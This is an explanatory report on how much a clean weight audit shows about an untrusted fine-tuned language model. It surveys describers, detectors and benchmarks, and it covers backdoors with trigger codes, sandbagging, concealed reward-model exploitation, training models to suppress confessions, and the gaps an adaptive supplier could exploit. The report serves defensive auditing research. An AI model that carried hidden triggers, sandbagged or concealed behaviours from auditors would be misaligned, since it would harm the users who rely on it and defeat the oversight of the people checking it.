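# How much assurance a clean weight inspection gives about an untrusted fine-tuned model

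## What does an audit of an untrusted fine-tune examine?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model, called the base model, on new data, usually to fit it to one job. The resulting model is called a fine-tune. People share many fine-tunes publicly. Hugging Face (2026), a company that runs a public model repository, counted more than 2 million public models on its site in 2025. Someone who downloads a fine-tune typically gets its weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, but not the data that shaped them. An audit of an untrusted fine-tune is an attempt to find out, before anyone relies on the model, whether its training taught it something harmful.

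A hypothetical clinic wants software to interview patients before they see a doctor, and an unfamiliar supplier offers a model fine-tuned for this. The model asks about symptoms, medicines and allergies, then writes a summary for the doctor. It does this well in the clinic's own trials, but the clinic still has three things to worry about.

One thing an audit looks for is hidden bias. The fine-tune might nudge patients toward one company's drugs, or record some patients' pain as milder than they described it, and no single conversation would reveal this. Asking the model outright may not help. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 test models, each given a known hidden behaviour so that researchers can measure how well auditing tools work. These behaviours include flattery of the user and secret loyalty to a country, and direct questioning does not reveal them.

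The clinic also fears a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made harmless backdoors in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. Their sample model answers "Are LLMs smart?" normally, but if the message opens with "Your SEP code is 432" followed by more digits, the answer is full of references to professional basketball. A wrong code has no effect. At the clinic, a phrase in a patient's message could make the fine-tune leave an allergy out of the summary. A tester who knew the format of the SEP trigger would have only a thousand prefixes to try, but the clinic does not know the format of any trigger in its model, or whether one exists.

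The remaining worry is weakened refusals. Developers train their models to decline certain requests, and later fine-tuning can undo some of this training even when the new data look innocent. A supplier who trained on ordinary intake dialogues might unknowingly give the clinic a model that answers dangerous drug questions that the base model would have declined. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez et al., 2026) studies such side effects by comparing 213 fine-tunes from Hugging Face, each with its base model, on 1,523 safety prompts.

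### The weight difference

A language model keeps most of its weights in matrices, which are large rectangular tables of numbers. The weight difference is ΔW = W − W₀, where W₀ is a matrix in the base model and W is the same matrix in the fine-tune, taken over every matrix that the training changed. If the auditor has a trusted copy of the base model, whatever the supplier added must lie in the weight difference, so the audit can concentrate on that. This approach assumes that the base model is sound, because a fault that was already there does not show up in the difference.

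Most of the tools for reading weight differences were built around LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced as a cheap way to fine-tune. LoRA leaves W₀ frozen and writes the change as a product of two thin matrices:

ΔW = BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and the person training the model picks it, usually far smaller than d or k. When an input vector x arrives, the base computes W₀x as before. Alongside it, A compresses x to r numbers, B expands those r numbers back to d, and the model adds the two results: h = W₀x + BAx. Training begins with every entry of B at zero, so the fine-tune starts out identical to the base and moves away from it only as A and B change. (In practice there is also a constant that scales BA. One can fold it into B, so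 it makes no difference here.)

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B and A each hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, for a total of 131,072, or 1/128 of the full matrix. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general formula. For a matrix with n_in inputs and n_out outputs, B and A together hold r(n_in + n_out) numbers at rank r, while the full matrix holds n_in × n_out. The total for B and A grows in proportion to the rank, and for this 4,096 by 4,096 matrix it would equal the full matrix's count at rank 2,048.

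A LoRA adapter is the small file that holds B and A for each changed matrix. The adapters in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), made for the small open model Qwen 2.5 1.5B, change seven matrices in each of 28 layers, so an auditor has 196 separate products BA to examine in each adapter. Hu and colleagues cut the file for one fine-tune from 350 GB to 35 MB on the much larger GPT-3. Files this small are easy to share, which is a large part of why strangers' adapters are now so common.

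An auditor should inspect the product BA, because it is what acts on the model. Infinitely many pairs of B and A give the same ΔW. For example, doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves the product unchanged. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) warn in *W2T* that a tool trained on the two factors may therefore fit the particular split instead of the change itself.

### How the fine-tune arrives

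The auditor may be the clinic, a firm it hires, or the company that runs the training. The fine-tune can arrive in three forms, and the form determines what there is to inspect.

**Training data sent to a provider.** The supplier uploads examples of the responses it wants, and a provider trains the model and hosts it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes such a service. A provider that audits its own service can see more than anyone else. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested an AI agent that could read the training data and question both the base model and the fine-tune before giving the job a risk score from 0 to 10. The clinic, a customer further down the line, sees only what the provider chooses to pass on.

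OpenAI is phasing out this route. According to its *Deprecations* page, it closed fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and its remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Other providers still offer fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' Tinker service, for example, trains LoRA adapters on open models and lets customers download the resulting weights. A supplier can therefore train with a provider and still give the clinic only a file.

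**An adapter for a base that the auditor holds** arrives as a file of weights and a short settings file. The auditor can multiply out BA for each matrix directly, provided that the base is the right one, which it may not be. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) drew random samples of public adapters, 40 for each family of base models, and checked them against the base that the study had declared for that family. Among the adapters that loaded, between 43% and 96% did not match, depending on the family. Many of these are good adapters for some other base, such as a neighbouring version of the same model, so the figure does not measure bad faith. But a family name on a download page is poor evidence of the base, and if the clinic adds ΔW to the wrong one, it will audit a different model from the one that was trained.

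Some files have more obvious defects. In *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) discarded such files while gathering 958 usable adapters for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct. Some had dimensions that contradicted the stated base model, and others contained abnormally large or invalid numbers.

**A complete set of weights.** Here the supplier sends every matrix W in full. Cloud hosts accept such deliveries; AWS's *Use Custom model import to import a customized open-source model* allows text models of up to 200 GB. The auditor has to subtract the trusted base, matrix by matrix, to get the weight difference. If the supplier trained a LoRA adapter and then merged it into the base, the subtraction gives back BA, apart from rounding. If the supplier trained all the weights, the difference may have no compact form, and a tool built for adapters has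 to approximate it. The instructions for *LoRAcle*, a publicly available weight-reading tool, are to reduce each difference to rank 16 and feed in the result. The tool's report therefore does not cover anything the reduction drops.

These forms differ in where they put the trust boundary, the line between what the auditor controls (data, training run, weights, tools) and what the supplier controls. A provider that audits its own service controls the training run, while a clinic with a downloaded file controls only its tools and its copy of the base, so the supplier can take as long as it likes to prepare the weights. The clinic can partly make up for this with provenance, meaning verifiable records of who made the fine-tune and from which base, data and training run, but without such records it has to rely on the supplier's claims.

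### Describers, detectors and the clean verdict

Auditors want tools that work from the weights because they do not know a backdoor's trigger. Repositories also rarely have the training data, as Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) note in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*. And there are too many adapters to test each at length. Liu and colleagues report hundreds of thousands on Hugging Face.

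Audit tools are either detectors or describers. A detector computes a score from the weights and uses it to classify the fine-tune as suspicious or not. The detector that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built reduces an adapter to 20 numbers, turns these into a score between 0 and 1, and flags the adapter if the score reaches a threshold. A describer puts into words what the model learned through a change in its weights. Goel and colleagues attach a second adapter to the fine-tune, trained to make the combined model describe what it has learned. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extend this method to larger models and a wider range of behaviours. In *LoRAcles*, a language model takes the adapter's weights as input and answers questions about them, so an auditor doesn't have to run the fine-tune.

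A clean verdict means that a describer or detector reported nothing of concern under a decision rule fixed beforehand. A detector's rule is its threshold. A describer produces text, so someone must decide which texts count as clean. Researchers can compare that text with the behaviour they planted. In one experiment, Shenoy and colleagues condense a describer's answers into five candidate behaviours, and a language model then checks whether any of them matches the true one. The clinic has no known behaviour to match against, so its rule has to specify the questions, the number of answers, the reader, the kinds of statement that would be alarming in an intake assistant, and how often a statement must recur before it counts.

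It is hard to decide how often a claim must recur before it counts, because describers make false claims. Shenoy and colleagues tested theirs on models that had other faults but did not sandbag (deliberately underperform), and it reported sandbagging in 15.8% of answers. If harmless fine-tunes drew some false alarming claim at the same rate, and the clinic flagged a model when any of 20 independent answers contained such a claim, it would flag about 97% of harmless fine-tunes. A stricter rule can miss real faults. Nine of the test models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher, and the describer correctly reported this in only 7% to 28% of answers, depending on the model. A rule that required the same claim in half of the answers would most likely pass all nine.

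These percentages concern different behaviours, so they can't tell the clinic where to set its cut-off. But they show that the verdict can depend on the choice of rule, and that a clinic that reads the answers before deciding what counts as alarming can reach whichever verdict it prefers. The rule should also cover partial answers. In the cipher experiment, the describer's answer included the harmful compliance but not the cipher. That should be enough for a clinic to flag the model, even if the answer doesn't identify the trigger.

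Once there is a rule, the tool can be wrong in two ways.

| | Tool flags the fine-tune | Tool gives a clean verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune is harmful | correct | miss |
| Fine-tune is harmless | false alarm | correct |

The miss rate is the share of harmful fine-tunes that receive a clean verdict, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless fine-tunes that the tool flags. The value of a clean verdict depends on both rates. Its likelihood ratio is the miss rate divided by one minus the false-alarm rate. A tool that passes 20 of 100 harmful fine-tunes and 90 of 100 harmless ones has a ratio of 0.20 / 0.90, or about 0.22. A tool that passes everything has a ratio of 1, so its clean verdict is no evidence that a fine-tune is harmless.

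False alarms deserve more attention than they get in some research settings. Egler and colleagues point out that in the auditing game that inspired their work, the players knew the model was misaligned and only had to find out how. The clinic does not know whether anything is wrong, and it will soon stop using a tool that flags most honest suppliers.

A miss rate also describes only the fine-tunes it was measured on. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues say they assume an attacker who does not adapt to their detector. An adaptive adversary is a supplier who knows how the audit works and prepares the fine-tune to pass it. A rate measured without such a supplier may not hold against one, and the clinic cannot tell from the file whether its supplier is adaptive.

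How much this matters depends on whether the clinic uses the verdict for triage or certification. Triage means using a quick test to decide which models to examine more closely first. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues present their detector as a way to triage a whole repository, and Yoshida and colleagues propose using a model's description of its own changes as a quick first check before full safety testing. Certification is a formal statement, on which others may rely, that a model has a particular property. A clinic with thirty candidate adapters could use a detector's scores to choose which five to test this week. If it still tested the rest before using them, a miss would only delay the discovery of a bad adapter. But if the clinic told its doctors that the intake model has no backdoor, based only on a clean verdict, patients would be exposed to any backdoor the detector had missed.

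## How do tools that describe a fine-tune in words work, and what do they miss?

A describer has to turn millions of changed weights into a sentence or two of English. To build one, researchers make many fine-tunes whose behaviour they chose themselves, so they know the correct description of each, and then train a language model to produce those descriptions. The describer's ability to recognise a behaviour depends heavily on which fine-tunes it was trained on.

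### Diff Interpretation Tuning

In their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, Goel and colleagues first choose a description and then make a fine-tune that matches it. For the description "Harry Potter", they tell an ordinary language model to respond as a Harry Potter fan, collect its responses to many prompts, and fine-tune the base model on them. This gives them a fine-tune Mᵢ, a question qᵢ ("What topic have you been trained on?") and a correct answer yᵢ ("Harry Potter"). They repeat this for thousands of topics.

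They then attach a second LoRA adapter, A, to each of these fine-tunes in turn. Training leaves the fine-tunes as they are and changes only A, so as to reduce the loss

L(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ log P(yᵢₜ | qᵢ, earlier tokens of yᵢ)

Here n is the number of fine-tunes, yᵢₜ is the t-th token of the correct description of the i-th fine-tune (a token is a word or a piece of one), and P is the probability that Mᵢ, with A attached, gives to that token. The loss is low when this probability is high for every token of the correct descriptions. The same A is used for thousands of fine-tunes with different descriptions, so it cannot do well by giving the same reply every time and has to draw on what each fine-tune has changed.

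The first test used 4,760 rank-1 adapters, each with a favourite topic hidden behind a numerical code like the SEP trigger. The describer trained on 4,660 of them and then described the other 100, and a language model graded its answers from 1 to 5. With Qwen3-4B as the base, it averaged 4.76. Asking the fine-tunes directly scored 1.21, and asking them 20 ordinary questions and having another model guess the topic scored 1.38. The describer still scored above 4.5 when the trigger was an invisible character, a kind of trigger it had not trained on. So it can report what a backdoor does even when the auditor, like the clinic, does not have the trigger.

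The tool could not report the trigger. Goel and colleagues trained another version to name the three-digit code, and it got 0 of 100 right on each of five models, no better than random guessing. They suggest that finding the trigger may be an inherently harder problem. Similarly, someone reading a short program that compares its input with a scrambled password can see what the program will return but not which password it accepts.

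A more important failure for an auditor is that a describer trained on one kind of change can fail on another. The same researchers trained a second describer to recover the headline behind a set of invented news stories, and it scored 4.22 on that task. When they swapped the tasks, the topic describer scored 1.25 on headlines and the headline describer scored 1.22 on topics, about what direct questions achieve. If the clinic had used the topic describer to look for a tendency to understate pain, a clean verdict would have given it almost no assurance, because the tool had not been trained to describe that kind of tendency.

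### Introspection adapters

Shenoy and colleagues kept this arrangement but widened the collection of examples. They built 682 test models in eight families, then trained a describer on them and called it an introspection adapter.

| Family | Models | Example of a behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools whatever the subject |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds a made-up time of day |
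| Backdoors | 100 | Introduces errors only when asked to fix spelling |
| Heuristic following | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Harmful roleplay | 100 | Plays down fire risks |
| Benign roleplay | 100 | Acts as a medical expert who stresses safety |
| Obscured malign | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence, with harmless quirks as distraction |
| Sandbaggers | 28 | Answers maths questions correctly only if given a password |

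The adapter is trained in two stages. The first is supervised training on 90% of the behaviours, with the loss given above. The second is meant to reduce invented reports and uses direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. To build preference pairs, the researchers had the adapter describe models with the remaining 10% of behaviours, and another language model graded each description from 1 to 10 against the truth. The preferred answer in each pair had to score at least 7 and beat the other by at least 2 points. The researchers also paired true descriptions with descriptions of unrelated behaviours. The second stage made the adapter more accurate, both on behaviours from the training families and on other models.

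Model size mattered most. Among Qwen3 models, the share of correct answers on held-out behaviours rose from 37.7% with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% with 14 billion, while without the adapter it stayed below 10% at every size. Adding training families also helped, but mainly with behaviours of the same general kind. A 14-billion-parameter describer's score on held-out behaviours from the training families rose from 20.5% with one family to 64.4% with seven. On AuditBench, whose models came from a different source, its score rose from 1.9% with one family to 10.0% with five, then stopped improving.

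The mix of families in the training set also affects how readily the describer reports harm. When Shenoy and colleagues included the benign roleplay models in training, correct reports on misaligned AuditBench models fell from an average of 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect that training on a hundred helpful models biased the adapter toward reporting helpfulness. This result suggests that adding harmless examples, the obvious way to reduce false alarms, may also make the describer miss more misaligned models.

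The adapter can also reveal some faults in the base model, which the weight difference does not contain. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two behaviours. When fine-tuning added the behaviours after the adapter had been trained, the adapter described them in 22% and 26% of its answers. When the behaviours were already in the base model used to train the adapter, the rates were 8% and 10%. An auditor who doubts the base model should therefore expect less help from this tool.

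### LoRAcles: reading the weights without running the fine-tune

In both of these methods, the describer is the suspect model with an extra adapter attached. *LoRAcles* uses a separate model, which answers questions about the fine-tune from its adapter weights alone.

The weights first have to take a form that a language model can read. Any weight difference can be written as a sum of simple pieces, ordered from largest to smallest:

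ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

This is its singular value decomposition. Each piece responds to inputs that point in the direction v and pushes the output in the direction u, by an amount that depends on the size σ. *LoRAcle*, a version for Qwen3-Coder-30B, keeps up to 16 pieces for each of seven matrices in each of 48 layers. From each piece it takes whichever direction, u or v, lies in the space the model's layers use to pass information to one another. The result is 16 × 48 × 7 = 5,376 direction tokens of 2,048 numbers each. They are the same length as the vectors that represent words inside the model, so they can be used in place of those vectors.

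The developer ceselder, in *loracle-olmo3-32b-v3 (injection gain α=2)*, explains how they enter a reader based on Olmo 3.1 32B. The prompt contains a run of placeholders. Near the start of the computation, the program changes the vector h at each placeholder to

h′ = h + 2‖h‖v̂

where ‖h‖ is the length of h and v̂ is the direction token scaled to length 1. The base model stays frozen, and an interpreter adapter, trained for the purpose, turns the result into an answer.

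The factor of 2 mattered. With a factor of 1, the reader's loss was the same whether it received the right adapter's direction tokens or another adapter's, so it was producing plausible text without using them. With a factor of 2, the loss was 1.926 with the right tokens and 2.470 with the wrong ones. Fluent output is no evidence that a describer's output depends on the weights, but an auditor can run the same check on any describer to test whether it does.

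Training examples for LoRAcles are also easier to produce. The researchers train each small adapter on a few ordinary documents and then train the reader to answer questions about those documents, so nobody has to invent a behaviour. This let them train the reader on up to 100,000 adapters. In one published example, the question is what the model was trained to know or do, and the answer describes practical advice on managing asthma. *LoRAcles* reports the best results so far on AuditBench, and some success at naming backdoor triggers that consist of a subject or meaning, which no earlier tool had managed to a useful degree.

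They also report that LoRAcles are prone to invent findings and currently reveal only the most salient changes in behaviour. ceselder's reader shows a mild form of the first problem. It correctly described crushers, granite and aggregate production for an adapter trained on stone-crushing machinery, but specific names in such descriptions can be wrong. The second problem is worse for the clinic. The most salient change in its fine-tune is surely that the model now interviews patients, and a correct description of that change could easily omit a slight preference for one company's drugs. Han and colleagues, who built a different reader of adapter weights, advise treating such tools as aids to analysis, not as definitive judgments about a model's safety.

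### What AuditBench measures

Most of the main results for describers come from AuditBench. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours and trained each into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, producing 56 models. They trained half of the models on chat transcripts that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with an equal number of ordinary conversations. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents that describe a model with the behaviour.

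At first, the models' answers often included confessions of the behaviour, so a second round of training was used to suppress them. An automated attacker tried to extract confessions, and a language model rewrote the successful cases to remove anything that revealed the behaviour. All the models were trained on the rewritten versions. Half were also trained on the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, which made that half harder to audit.

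The auditor in these tests is an investigator agent, a language model (Claude Haiku 4.5) that questions the target, with or without extra tools, and then submits ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent makes 16 runs on each model, and a run succeeds if any of the ten guesses is right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best black-box tool (one that uses only the target's inputs and outputs). That tool drops the chat format and has the target continue a variety of raw texts written by a second model.

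With an introspection adapter, the agent succeeded in 59% of runs. Shenoy and colleagues compare this with 53% for the next-best method, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for text completion, which is only about one point lower. The clinic needs access to the weights to use an introspection adapter, and on these figures the adapter does very little better than a good method that works without them.

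The remaining 41% is not a miss rate, because the agent always submits ten guesses and never reports that a model is clean. The benchmark also cannot yield a false-alarm rate, because all 56 models contain something hidden. A clinic given ten guesses about its intake model would still have to decide whether to believe any of them.

Shenoy and colleagues also report that the adapter gave a correct description for 50 of the 56 models, or 89%. This is a much easier standard, because a model counts if at least one of the adapter's 50 answers about it is correct. If the answers were independent, an adapter that was right only 5% of the time would still produce at least one correct answer in 50 about 92% of the time. Someone who already knows the hidden behaviour can pick that answer out. The clinic, which doesn't know it, would see one answer about, say, loyalty to a drug company among 49 others,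 many of them false but also alarming. The 89% figure is best read as a sign that the adapter can extract some information about the behaviour from most of the models.

Results also varied widely by training method around the 58.0% average. On models trained on documents, text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs, depending on how the models were trained not to confess. The four groups are the same size, so the average for models trained on demonstrations was about 31%. In the hardest group, which combined demonstrations with the stronger training against confession, success averaged 22.2% across all tools, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A supplier of an intake assistant would most naturally train it on example dialogues, so the lower figures are more relevant to the clinic.

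False leads hurt even the agent's results. One tool alters the target model's internal computation to make it more honest, but models altered this way often reported faults they did not have. The agent followed up on these reports instead of asking better questions, and its success rate fell to 22.3%, well below its rate with chat alone.

### Ciphers, hidden aims and false alarms

Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapter on three kinds of model unlike those it was trained on. None of these models was designed specifically to resist introspection adapters, as a supplier's model might be.

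The first models tested were the nine cipher models described earlier, which behave normally in plain language. For each model, the researchers condensed the adapter's answers into five candidate behaviours, and repeated this five times. At least one candidate was correct in 26 of 45 attempts (57.8%), and seven of the nine models had a correct candidate at least once. This is a good result for a tool with no cipher models in its training, because someone who read only the cipher models' training data might have found nothing wrong. But the condensing step always produces five candidates, so the figure measures only how often the list includes a correct answer, not how often an honest fine-tune would produce an equally alarming list.

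Another model had learned to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. It had 52 separate habits that served this aim. With the adapter, the model's answers to 100 general questions revealed 16 of these habits, compared with 2 without it, but never stated the aim. The adapter's training examples had paired each model with a single behaviour, so it had not been trained to find a common purpose behind many. At the clinic, a describer might report that the model often recommends follow-up appointments and asks about insurance early, but leave a human reader to notice that both serve the supplier's sales.

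The last test used two sandbagging models that had defeated ten other detection methods in an earlier audit exercise. The adapter claimed some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of its responses about them, compared with 15.8% for other misaligned models. That difference is a signal where earlier methods had found none, but it calls for caution. The researchers counted any claim of deliberate underperformance, even when the details were wrong. The details were usually wrong, and the responses tended to name subjects and passwords from the adapter's own training examples. The test covered only two models and included no harmless ones for comparison. Shenoy and colleagues point out that the adapter may have picked up some incidental similarity between these two models and the sandbaggers in its training set.

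They also warn that the adapter has a high false-positive rate and tends to report the behaviours it was trained on even in models that lack them. This is especially common when they attach it to the base model, which has no fine-tuning to describe. An easy precaution for the clinic would be to run the adapter on the base model and on a few harmless fine-tunes of its own. A claim that appears in all of these reports is weak evidence about the supplier's model.

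### How much of what a model learned can be written down?

A short description may be correct and still leave out what matters. Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026), in *From LoRA to Language*, set a harder task: they try to recover a skill document from an adapter that holds the same skill in weights. A skill document is a set of written instructions that tells an AI agent how to do a kind of job. They then count how many of the document's key instructions they recovered.

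Their most successful method, which resembles Diff Interpretation Tuning, attaches the adapter to its base model and trains a second adapter that makes the combined model write out the document. Two versions recovered 39% and 44% of the instructions in 37 documents not used in training. When given another skill's adapter instead, they recovered at most 1.5%, so the content came from the adapter.

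Training had stored the document's text in these adapters. Swadha and colleagues then used 41 other documents to make a second kind, training adapters to answer requests as if they had read a document without ever showing them the text. The same writers recovered only 1% to 2% of the instructions from these adapters, less than the 8% they scored with the wrong adapter attached. Yet the adapters had learned the skill, since attaching them to the base model with no document gave 47% to 58% of the benefit of the document itself.

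The comparison slightly disadvantages the writers, which were trained only on adapters that store text. A writer trained on adapters of the second kind did better, at about 7%, but it had only 45 of them and memorised them. Introspection adapters, which were also trained mostly on models that had learned from example responses, often produce a correct sentence. Still, the gap agrees with what Sheshadri and colleagues found on AuditBench, where models that had learned from written descriptions were much easier to audit than those that had learned from demonstrations. A describer may reveal that the clinic's model plays down pain, but the clinic should not expect it to show for which patients or under what conditions.

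Tools that read the weights without running them recovered little. One looked up words and stock instructions that matched the weights and recovered 22%, less than the 27% from copying the most similar document in the training set. Another learned to translate the weights into a prompt for a writer, which also received the matched words and instructions as text. It scored 22.7% with the right adapter and 22.5% with the wrong one, so the writer was using that text and not the translated weights. The weights did reveal the subject, since a matching program picked the correct document out of 237 candidates for all 37 adapters. LoRAcles may do better than these tools because their developers trained on many more adapters. Swapping in the wrong adapter raised the reader's loss by 0.544 in ceselder's test but by only 0.001 here, though the two tests used different material.

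Swadha and colleagues had more success with an agent that runs the base model and the fine-tune side by side and writes down where they differ. They trained two adapters to play a text-based household game well and to follow one pointless rule, such as checking the inventory just before the winning move. The agent stated the right rule in 10 of 12 sessions and never stated a wrong one. But these adapters followed their rule in more than 80% of games, which made it easy to observe. If a backdoor's trigger never came up, the two models would play alike and the agent would have no difference to report. On the ordinary version of the game, the agent also wrote nearly as good a guide from an unrelated adapter. Players who used that guide succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 58% for the guide from the relevant adapter, because a capable model can guess most of what good household play involves.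 An auditor could likewise mistake a sensible guess about how an intake assistant ought to behave for a description of what the fine-tune does.

### Why test models may be easier to read than real fine-tunes

Nearly all of these results come from narrow fine-tunes, models trained on data about one thing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, show that it is unusually easy to tell what such models were trained on. They gave the base model and the fine-tune the same random web text and compared their activations, the intermediate values that a model computes as it reads. They averaged the difference over 10,000 texts, using only the first five tokens of each. Although the text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, the average difference pointed to words from the fine-tuning data. For a model trained on risky financial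 advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

An agent with this information and five exchanges with the models identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning in 91% of 33 test models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it in 39%, even with 50 exchanges.

Minder and colleagues favour overfitting as the explanation. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by leaning toward baking all the time, even on the first word of an unrelated page. They tested this by replacing the fine-tune's activations along that one direction with those of the base model. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse, and in two of three models predictions on ordinary text got better. When they mixed unrelated text into the fine-tuning data, most of the trace disappeared, although some of the models then learned the intended facts less well.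 The broad fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. Adaptation to a specialist domain left weaker traces that were still partly detectable.

These experiments concern activations, so they do not prove that describers depend on the same constant lean. But the describers were trained and tested on narrow fine-tunes, and Sheshadri and colleagues list this among the limitations of AuditBench. Some test models are more realistic than others. In the rare-quirk family, for example, only 6% to 15% of training responses show the quirk. An intake assistant trained on 20,000 honest dialogues and a few hundred slanted ones would look more like that family than like a model that talks about basketball whenever its code appears. Its strongest trace would presumably be of medical interviewing, which is what the supplier says it was trained for.

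### Attempts to widen coverage

If describers fail on fine-tunes unlike those they trained on, one remedy is more variety in training. Making new test models is expensive, and Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, found a way to get additional ones almost for free. They take two fine-tunes of the same base and average their weights:

θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Earlier research had found that such a blend tends to behave like a mixture of the two originals. A language model merges the two descriptions into one, and the blend becomes a new training example.

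Without the blends, a describer trained on 520 fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B soon memorised them, and its results on AuditBench stopped improving after about 300 training steps. When blends made up three quarters of the examples, the share of correct answers rose by 4.7 percentage points. That is a relative gain of 31%, which implies a rise from about 15% to about 20%.

The gain was largest, at 7.3 points, for models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confession, which were also the hardest group for the investigator agent. It was only 0.36 points for models that had learned from documents and had the same training against confession. For this second group, the ordinary describer had barely improved on having no describer, and Boëlle and colleagues think the group may be too far from the training examples for blends of them to help. They also acknowledge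 that averaging can only recombine behaviours already in the collection. Averaging therefore can't add a kind of harm that no training example contained.

Yoshida and colleagues sought a different kind of variety by using the 213 public fine-tunes described earlier. Other people had made these for their own purposes, so the researchers had to measure the models' behavior to get training labels. For each of 13 categories of harmful request, a language model scored the responses of the base model and the fine-tune from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The difference between the average scores determined whether the fine-tune was labeled safer, riskier or unchanged.

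An ordinary introspection adapter works from the input to each layer and adds its output to the fine-tune's. The Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter instead takes the base model's output W₀x and the fine-tune's contribution BAx as two separate inputs, so it can respond directly to the change.

When the models were new to the adapter but the categories were not, it named the direction of change correctly in 72.6% of cases on Qwen3-14B and 60.6% on Gemma3-12B. Always giving the most common answer would have been right in 64.6% and 53.7% of cases. When both the models and the categories were new, the adapter scored 56.3% on Qwen, against 48.4% for the most common answer, and barely beat that baseline on Gemma, with 51.9% against 51.0%.

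Yoshida and colleagues also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal states and outputs a label without explanation. It did better than the adapter on average when the models were familiar and only the categories were new, and worse when the models were new. They conclude that the classification results alone do not show a clear practical advantage for describers. They do see an advantage in the adapter's ability to write a report of what changed, and these reports were consistently better than the self-descriptions the fine-tunes generated without it. A clinic worried about weakened refusals could use such a report to decide which categories of request to test first.

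## How do tools that flag suspicious weights work, and what do they miss?

A detector returns only a score, with no description. To build one, researchers gather known harmful and known harmless fine-tunes, compute some numbers from each one's weight difference from the base model, and fit a classifier that separates the two groups. The classifier will use any difference that separates them, so if the researchers made the harmful fine-tunes with one training method and the harmless ones with another, it may only tell the methods apart. An auditor therefore has to know what the harmless group contained to interpret a detector's accuracy.

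### Singular values

Most of these tools start from the singular values of the weight difference, the sizes σ₁, σ₂ and so on in the decomposition that LoRAcles use. Two tiny matrices show what they measure (a semicolon marks the end of a row):

M = [3 1; 1 3]

N = [3 3; 3 3]

M turns the input (1, 1) into (4, 4), a stretch of 4, and (1, −1) into (2, −2), a stretch of 2, so its singular values are 4 and 2. N turns (1, 1) into (6, 6) and (1, −1) into (0, 0), so its singular values are 6 and 0. As a change to a model, N acts only on the part of an input that lies along (1, 1).

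Four common statistics summarise this difference.

| Statistic | Formula | M | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading singular value | σ₁ | 4 | 6 |
| Frobenius norm (total size) | √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) | 4.47 | 6 |
| Energy concentration | σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …) | 0.67 | 1 |
| Spectral entropy (spread) | −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is σₖ's share of the sum | 0.64 | 0 |

A fifth statistic, kurtosis, is calculated from the matrix's entries instead of its singular values. It is high when a few entries are far more extreme than the rest.

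### A backdoor detector for LoRA adapters

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues presented the first version of their detector in February 2026, in *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*. They reasoned that a backdoor is a simple rule linking a trigger to a response, so training on it should produce a change dominated by one direction, like N, while ordinary learning should produce a change spread over more directions.

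The first version examines one layer of the model. It adds the changes to the layer's four attention projections (the query, key, value and output matrices, which move information between positions in the text) and computes the five statistics for the total. It then measures how many standard deviations each statistic is from its average across 400 clean adapters. Logistic regression combines the five results into a weighted score between 0 and 1. Kurtosis and energy concentration received about 80% of the weight.

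The benchmark consisted of those 400 clean adapters and 100 poisoned ones, all for Llama 3.2 3B. The researchers report 97% accuracy and a false alarm rate under 2%. On the test set of 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters, the detector missed two poisoned adapters and wrongly flagged one clean one, so the false alarm rate was exactly 2%.

The later version is the 20-number detector described earlier. It keeps the four projections separate and computes five statistics for each. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested it on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. For each family, they used 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters that the detector had not seen, and it classified all of them correctly.

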